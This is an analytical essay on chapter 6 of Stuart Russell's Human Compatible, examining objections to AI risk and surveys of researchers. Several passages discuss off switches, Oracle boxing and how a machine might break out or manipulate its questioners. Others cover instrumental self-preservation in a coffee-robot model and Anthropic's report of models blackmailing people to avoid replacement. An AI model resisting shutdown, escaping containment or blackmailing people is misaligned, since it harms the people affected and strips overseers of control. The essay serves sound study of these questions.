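Pinker is more optimistic and expects the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to take care of any serious risk, so he considers it counterproductive to draw attention to the risks of AI. Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people who point out how things might fail and then prevent it. He compares relying on that culture while telling those people to be quiet to telling a witness to a hit-and-run not to call an ambulance because someone will call one. He adds that nuclear physicists had an easier task than AI researchers because, after Hiroshima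 and Nagasaki, they did not need to persuade governments that their subject was dangerous.

In 2020 Pinker told the Future of Life Institute that he favoured anticipating failures and testing systems before using them. He objected to scenarios of human extinction, which he thought were drawing clever people away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. If a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss is enough to justify concern, he said, people should also prepare for the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils". Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea. He did not need the argument from tiny probabilities, because he was reasonably confident that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the century.

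They also disagreed about how much testing can achieve. Russell said Intel had tested the multiplication circuitry of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an error. Testing a superintelligent machine would be far harder, because the testers would have to simulate all the ways it might use the world to reach its objective.

### Off switches, boxes, teams and implants

The most common quick fix is to switch the machine off. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. In the magazine version, he compares the idea to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". The comparison works only for a machine already far better than people at planning in the real world, so it doesn't show that people couldn't switch off a weaker one.

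A second proposal is to build what researchers call an Oracle AI, a machine sealed in a box and used only to answer questions. It would read all the information it needed but have no direct internet access, and in the version Russell discusses it would answer only yes or no, or give a probability. He sees three difficulties (p. 162). The machine would study its surroundings and the people questioning it. If its objective was to give accurate answers quickly, it would have an incentive to break out to get more computing power, or to control the questioners so that they asked only easy questions. Nobody has built a firewall that is secure even against ordinary humans.

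Russell nevertheless takes the Oracle idea seriously. Researchers might limit the machine to conclusions that follow from its information, and check mathematically that it obeys this limit. They would still have to control how it chooses which calculations to do. But an Oracle is almost certainly easier to control than a general-purpose agent, and it would still be worth trillions of dollars, so developers might accept the restriction. In the scenario of the 2018 workshop, he would have urged them to build an Oracle. He had been more dismissive in June 2016, when he wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that sealing machines behind a firewall seemed unlikely to work.

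Alexander suggests a better objection to keeping AI in boxes in Slate Star Codex. Russell imagines a world in which nearly everyone uses AI for nearly everything, and boxing all of those systems would be as implausible as keeping electricity in a box. This objection would apply even if the boxes were perfectly secure, because it concerns whether people would accept them.

Kenny, the IBM executive, told Congress that his industry designs AI to augment human intelligence, not to replace workers. Russell thinks the idea of human–machine teams moves the discussion "forward a few inches" (p. 163), though he acknowledges that a cynic might call Kenny's claim public relations. A team fails if its members have different objectives, so the proposal draws attention to the problem of giving machines the right ones but doesn't solve it.

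The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines and welcomes it, while Musk, whose company Neuralink is developing brain implants, sees merging mainly as a defence. Russell does not rule out merging on technical grounds, because the brain learns to use cochlear implants and robot arms without anyone fully understanding how, and it might learn to use extra memory the same way. But he doubts that merging is the best future available, because if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, perhaps they made a mistake earlier on.

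### Would a machine want to survive?

Another proposal is to leave dangerous drives out of the machine. LeCun said in 2015 that AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation and no jealousy unless people built such "emotions" into them, and he saw no reason why anyone would. Pinker wrote that stories of AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, human intelligence comes with a desire to dominate because people evolved by competing with one another, but machine intelligence need not arise that way.

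Russell replies that the drives will appear without anyone adding them. A machine told to fetch the coffee will fail if someone switches it off first, so it has a reason to prevent this. Staying switched on and acquiring money or computing power are *instrumental goals*, subgoals that help to achieve almost any final goal, so a machine can pursue them without fearing death or wanting power for its own sake. Russell credits the idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro.

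LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador restated their view in *Scientific American* in 2019, and LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed. Russell offered a toy model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee, a person might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person. He said the best plan always includes pressing the button.

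Suppose the reward is 1 and *p* is the probability that the person switches the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button whenever *p* is above zero.

Zador objected that in reality people would retaliate. If an attack leads to the robot's destruction with probability *r*, the expected reward from attacking falls to 1 − *r*, and the robot attacks only if *r* is smaller than *p*. LeCun wanted designers to put a safeguard in the objective. If the safeguard is a penalty of *k* for harming someone, the robot attacks only if *k* is smaller than *p*, so a penalty of 1 rules out an attack. Russell's conclusion is correct in his model, and LeCun and Zador avoid it by changing the model. Russell disagrees with them about whether designers of real machines can foresee every harm that needs a penalty.

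LeCun also argued that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be incompetent not to include a way of correcting its objective later. He added that a second machine, built only to stop the first, would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, the moderator, understood Russell to mean that such machines could have faulty objectives too, and would be armed.

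LeCun argued that designers correct their mistakes, and said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that the example supported his own argument, since a company with billions of users had given its platform the wrong objective. Both were right about the example, since people made a mistake and then fixed it. They could fix it because Facebook's software could not resist. A more capable machine might resist, because changing its objective would make it do worse by its current one. LeCun's remedy therefore works only if designers can build machines that accept correction.

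LeCun ended by listing what he thought they agreed on, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives. He thought they disagreed about the risk of someone accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective nobody could change. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

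The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complained that nobody had discussed the right question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best plan, or that a machine will learn to seek it. His complaint is fair because a toy model shows only that the behaviour can arise. A contributor to *Artificial Intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of Russell's textbook, noted that designers could simply reward a machine for shutting itself down. This refutes Russell's claim in a *Vanity Fair* interview that a machine will want to survive given "any goal whatsoever", but not the more careful wording in *Human Compatible*, "more or less any definite objective" (p. 141).

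Pinker offered two counterexamples in the 2020 conversation. The first was that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, but the phone does not plan how to achieve an objective, so the argument does not apply to it. The second was that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. This fits Russell's account, in which a machine protects itself only as long as its survival serves its goal.

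### Would a smarter machine know what people meant?

Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out the right goals for itself. Russell answers with Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Making a self-driving car a better driver, for example, will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by seventeen (p. 167). The thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not show that dangerous combinations are likely. Pinker accepts the thesis and told Russell it was just a fancy name for David Hume's distinction between what people want and how they get it.

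Brooks and Pinker make a better objection. Brooks argued in 2017 that if a program were clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it, it would have to understand the problems it was causing them. Pinker finds it inconceivable that an AI could work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He thinks intelligence includes the ability to interpret what a speaker intends.

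Russell replies that the machine may well know it is causing problems for people, but that these problems are "none of its concern" (p. 168). Knowing what people want helps it predict what they will do, including how they might try to stop it. But nothing in the standard model makes it act on people's wishes unless those wishes are part of its objective.

This answers the argument that a machine that understands harm will therefore be safe, but it does not show that Brooks was wrong. In the sentence Russell quotes, Brooks says only that the machine would understand the harm, and Russell concedes that it might. Russell also assumes that the machine's objective stays separate from its understanding. If a machine can work out what people want, designers might be able to make those wishes its objective. Russell proposes something close to this, and credits Brooks and Pinker with "useful clues"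 (p. 169). People avoid upsetting others because they care about what others want and know that they don't know all of it, and Russell wants to build both traits into machines.

Pinker told the Future of Life Institute that a machine pursuing a single goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent". He said engineers give a car brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine, and do not need a warning against building a machine with one goal and control of the planet. Russell called the number of goals irrelevant, because any set of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures. He thought the danger lies in what the ranking leaves out. For example, nobody's list of human values includes the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

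Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between things its objective mentions and things it omits. Any unit given to the omitted things is wasted by the machine's own measure, so the best plan gives them nothing. A more intelligent machine will come closer to that plan. Adding goals reduces the number of omitted things but does not protect the rest. Pinker's strongest reply was that the same complexity that prevents designers from foreseeing every failure would also make it hard for a machine to become as powerful as these scenarios require.

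Language models have since provided some evidence on whether understanding is enough. In 2023, Russell told the World Economic Forum about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had kept urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave sensible advice and then went back to declaring its love for him. Russell thought the natural explanation was that it had acquired a goal in training, but he acknowledged that there could be other explanations.

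In more controlled tests for its 2025 report *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional workplaces where harmful acts, including blackmail, would help them avoid replacement or reach their assigned goals. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong and then blackmailed someone anyway. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

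## Why researchers reacted as they did, in Russell's account and in others

Russell thinks most of the arguments in chapter 6 are too weak to have persuaded able people on their merits, so he looks for other reasons they had for making them. He gives these reasons in brief remarks across the chapter, with little evidence.

### Russell's explanation

Russell introduces the "instantly regrettable remarks" by suggesting that a perceived threat to their life's work can lead usually thoughtful people to say things they would later want to retract (p. 146). He suspects two motives behind the AI100 panel's sentence about superhuman robots (pp. 149–150). The first is a wish for the gorilla problem to go away, which it does if human-level AI is impossible. The second is *tribalism*, an instinct to "circle the wagons" when people seem to be attacking AI. In the magazine version, Russell leaves out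 the first motive and calls tribalism "the main reason".

His fuller account of tribalism (pp. 159–160) starts from Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. One party sees almost no danger in machines and the other sees no remedy except destroying them all, so nobody works on keeping control of them. Russell thinks much the same happened with nuclear power, genetically modified crops and fossil fuels. Supporters of each technology hid its risks and called their critics Luddites, while opponents insisted that the risks had no solution. Each side treated members who conceded a point as traitors, so the most extreme people ended up speaking for everyone.

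In 2016 Russell met advisers to the British prime minister, David Cameron, at 10 Downing Street. They were afraid that AI would be regulated too early and too strictly, as they thought genetically modified crops had been in Europe. Russell grants that they had a point, even though their concern was close to the AI100 panel's warning about public fear and suspicion, which he treats as a call for silence. He instead advises researchers to prevent a backlash by working on the risks themselves. He adds that saying AI will be powerful enough to affect the whole world is a compliment to the field.

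Russell is inconsistent about how far tribalism has gone. He writes on page 160 that the debate is "in danger of becoming tribal", but he has already used tribalism to explain what researchers wrote in 2016 (pp. 150, 154). His only evidence about the AI100 panel's motives is the sentence he is trying to explain. He does answer his opponents' arguments as well as speculate about their motives. But when an argument has a reasonable version, as Ng's and Kelly's do, there is less need for a hidden motive to explain why someone made it.

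In the next chapter, Russell discusses a related failure, asking why AI researchers had ignored uncertainty about a machine's objective for so long. He suspects that most of them "simply bought into the standard model" (p. 176). This explanation doesn't depend on fear or loyalty, and it could also account for some of the remarks in chapter 6, because someone who has always taken objectives as given may not notice the King Midas problem.

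### The Luddite Award

Russell's most vivid example of tribal behaviour is the award that ITIF, the Washington think tank, gave to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January 2016 that the alarmists had won 27 per cent of a public vote, the largest share among the ten nominees ITIF had chosen. The award is poor evidence of what AI researchers thought, because the public chose the winner from ITIF's list.

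In the book, Russell objects to the label "Luddite" but leaves out concessions that Atkinson made in the announcement. Atkinson said that Musk and Hawking were pioneers of science and technology and not personally Luddites, and that it was hard to think of anyone who had invested as much as Musk in AI research, including research on safety. He objected to the effect of their warnings on support for AI.

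Russell was also involved in the dispute himself. ITIF published its list of nominees on 21 December 2015. Three days later, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that if Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. They also argued that Atkinson's fear for AI's funding looked unfounded, because AI had attracted more investment than ever during two years of debate about its risks. This was the better argument, but Russell did not reuse it in chapter 6.

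Some scientists disagreed with ITIF. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on the Association for Computing Machinery's Ubiquity blog, called the awards "dumb". According to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*, the journal *Nature* defended Musk's and Hawking's worries as legitimate.

### Other accounts of the same years

Scott Alexander, an outsider who shared the worry, published a list of concerned researchers on Slate Star Codex in May 2015. He feared the list would suggest that the field was split into believers and sceptics, which was not his impression. The sceptics in the press kept arguing that nobody was near human-level AI and that banning research would be idiotic, and he thought the leaders of the other side agreed with both points.

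Alexander described LeCun as probably the most vocal sceptic, but LeCun had said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising warranted thought, precautions and guidelines. Eric Horvitz, a research chief at Microsoft, had "mixed feelings" about a runaway AI but thought the stakes were high enough to justify some work. Alexander concluded that both sides wanted a couple of bright people to start on the problem, and that neither wanted panic or a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) endorsed his view that there was less controversy than one might expect.

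Russell quotes Alexander's conclusion with approval at the end of chapter 6 (pp. 169–170), although it fits badly with his own account. If both sides want the same thing, either they are not tribes or they are quarrelling mainly about tone. By 2019 Russell also wanted far more than the believers Alexander described. He called for "reshaping and rebuilding the foundations of AI" (p. 160), which is more than a couple of bright people could do.

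Alexander's post includes an earlier remark by Russell that senior researchers who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. This supports Russell's idea that people are reluctant to break ranks. Public statements, which make up most of chapter 6, may therefore understate how worried researchers were.

Alexander had become harsher by 2020. In his Slate Star Codex review, he described the book as an "artifact", meaning proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about, and he called chapter 6 its highlight in that sense. He also thought some of the counterarguments deserved contempt. He quoted the magazine's wording on tribalism, which gave his readers a simpler theory than the one in the book.

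Max Tegmark, an organiser of the Puerto Rico meeting, treats it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* as the point at which AI safety entered the mainstream. He had reason to rate his own meeting highly, but Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Horvitz, a past president, provide some support for his account. In *Communications of the ACM* in October 2015, they doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely but urged computer scientists to keep studying how people might lose control of machines. They also warned about machines that follow instructions too literally, which is close to the King Midas problem. Their position is neither denial nor deflection, and Russell does not discuss it in chapter 6.

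Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, replied to Russell in the *New York Times* soon after the book came out. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) argues that emotions, desires and social judgment are inseparable parts of general intelligence. In her view, nobody could simply "insert" goals into a generally intelligent machine. The machine would develop its goals by living in human society, and common sense would restrain how it pursued them. She expected such machines to be many decades, if not centuries, away.

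Mitchell borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. People cannot use the speed of their neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking computer might be no better at sums than they are. Language models partly support his point, since they can make mistakes in long calculations when they work without tools. But they can also write and run programs, so a machine can combine flexible thinking with mechanical speed.

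Her main claim resembles those of Pinker and Brooks, but she goes further by denying that understanding people can be separated from sharing their values. She admits that she cannot prove this. The disagreement is about how minds work, and loyalty is not needed to explain it. However, she calls her opponents the "superintelligentsia", which is the kind of name-calling Russell complains about.

### What surveys show about dismissal

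Surveys give a better idea of how common dismissal was. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21 per cent) replied, in May and June 2016, shortly before the AI100 report. Each person answered a random selection of the questions. Some questions included an excerpt from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pose a risk, and asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem and how valuable it was to work on that problem now compared with other problems in the field.

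| Is it an important problem? | Share | Value of working on it now | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less | 22% |
| Not important | 19% | Less | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | About the same | 28% |
| Important | 34% | More | 7% |
| Among the most important | 5% | Much more | 1.4% |

Only 11 per cent denied the problem outright, and 70 per cent thought it at least moderately important. But 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes the results as "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. This is fair for the premises, but it overstates support for the conclusion that researchers should start work.

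The respondents had just read part of Russell's case, which may have made them more sympathetic to it. They had also spent less time in the field than a sample of non-respondents (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations. Most of the researchers Russell criticises were senior, so the survey may understate how many senior researchers dismiss the warnings.

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction within 100 years still ranged from about zero to near certainty, with a mean of 14.4 per cent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A few very high answers can raise a mean, so this figure does not show that the typical researcher had become more worried since 2016, when the median estimate for the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 per cent.

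Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put several of the arguments in Russell's chapter to AI experts almost word for word. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses, about 10 per cent. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed |
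|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

If the same people answered every question, at least 19 per cent agreed both that AGI was too distant to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two views are compatible, because a catastrophe need not involve AGI. Classifying someone as a denier because of one remark can therefore be misleading.

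Russell's quotations therefore represent the arguments reasonably well but the field poorly. More than a third of Field's respondents still accepted several of these arguments in the mid-2020s, so they were not rare. But Russell took many of his quotations from the press, and Alexander had complained in 2015 that journalists kept returning to the same few sceptics, such as Ng and LeCun. Other researchers did make similar remarks. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, quotes Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic, although Russell does not predict a sudden awakening either.

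In Chapter 6, Russell also doesn't directly answer the most common objection of 2016, which was that the risk is real but other work is more valuable for now. He lists "the importance of doing something else entirely" as a form of deflection (p. 154), but in that part of the chapter he answers only people who ask about AI's benefits.

### Other explanations

Like Russell, Yampolskiy (2021) looks for causes of the scepticism. His *AI Risk Skepticism* compares it with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Both men start from the view that the sceptics are wrong. They also work on AI safety, so anyone who explains the sceptics' beliefs by their careers should ask whether careers explain Russell's and Yampolskiy's beliefs too.

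Uncertainty about dates explains a good deal of the reaction. On average, respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. Alexander pointed out on Slate Star Codex that the median date moved from 2062 to 2139 when a logically similar question was worded differently. People this unsure could sincerely say that it was too soon to worry. But respondents who had studied in Asia expected such machines in 30 years and those who had studied in North America in 74, while seniority and citations made no clear difference. Shared background may therefore shape forecasts, which slightly supports Russell's account but is not evidence of loyalty to technology.

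Older researchers also remembered what had happened when AI failed to meet expectations. LeCun warned in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", as quoted in Alexander's 2015 post on Slate Star Codex. Researchers who remember this have a reason to play down all talk of superhuman machines, whether hopeful or fearful. This is close to Russell's explanation that researchers saw a threat to their life's work, but it is a more rational motive than he allows. The surge of investment that he and Tegmark pointed to in 2015 does not remove this motive, because hype can itself produce such a surge.

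Commercial interest is an obvious possible explanation for the researchers' reactions, but the evidence here does not suggest that it was the main one. LeCun, Ng, Kenny and Zuckerberg all worked for companies with a large stake in AI. The reporter Cade Metz opens *Genius Makers*, his 2021 history of the field, with Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bidding for a three-person company founded by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Yet DeepMind's founders signed the 2015 letter and helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting. Field's survey included only 18 people from industry. They were more inclined than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated (an average of 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), but less inclined to say that AGI was too far away or that people could always turn AI off.

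Some critics thought superintelligence was taking attention from more urgent problems. In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) accepted that superintelligent machines might be dangerous but considered many other risks more pressing and more probable. Weld made a similar complaint, citing job losses, when he signed the Asilomar principles in 2017. This explanation fits the 2016 survey best, because most respondents agreed that Russell had identified a real problem but ranked other work above it.

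Unfamiliarity with the arguments may also help explain the reaction. In Field's survey, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee-fetching robot, or had heard only the name. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. This counts against the "we're the experts" argument, though being worried may lead people to read more about the subject.

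Field also reports that online debate had begun to turn tribal, with insults such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Russell's point about tribalism therefore predicts later debate better than it explains what researchers said before 2019.

### How the story changed later

Russell has become more worried. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), an interviewer recalls asking him about the threat four years earlier. Russell said then that it was not a "visceral fear" and compared it to his concern about climate change. When asked again, he said it "feels quite a lot closer."

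In August 2026 Air Mail introduced an interview with Russell by saying that he had been calling AI both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s. "No one much listened," the magazine added, until ChatGPT and its rivals arrived and leaders from Donald Trump to Xi Jinping began to hear his warnings. This exaggerates how early he was sure and how completely people ignored him. He decided only in 2013 that the question belonged in mainstream research. Three years later, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about his argument, and most of those asked agreed that it pointed to a real problem.
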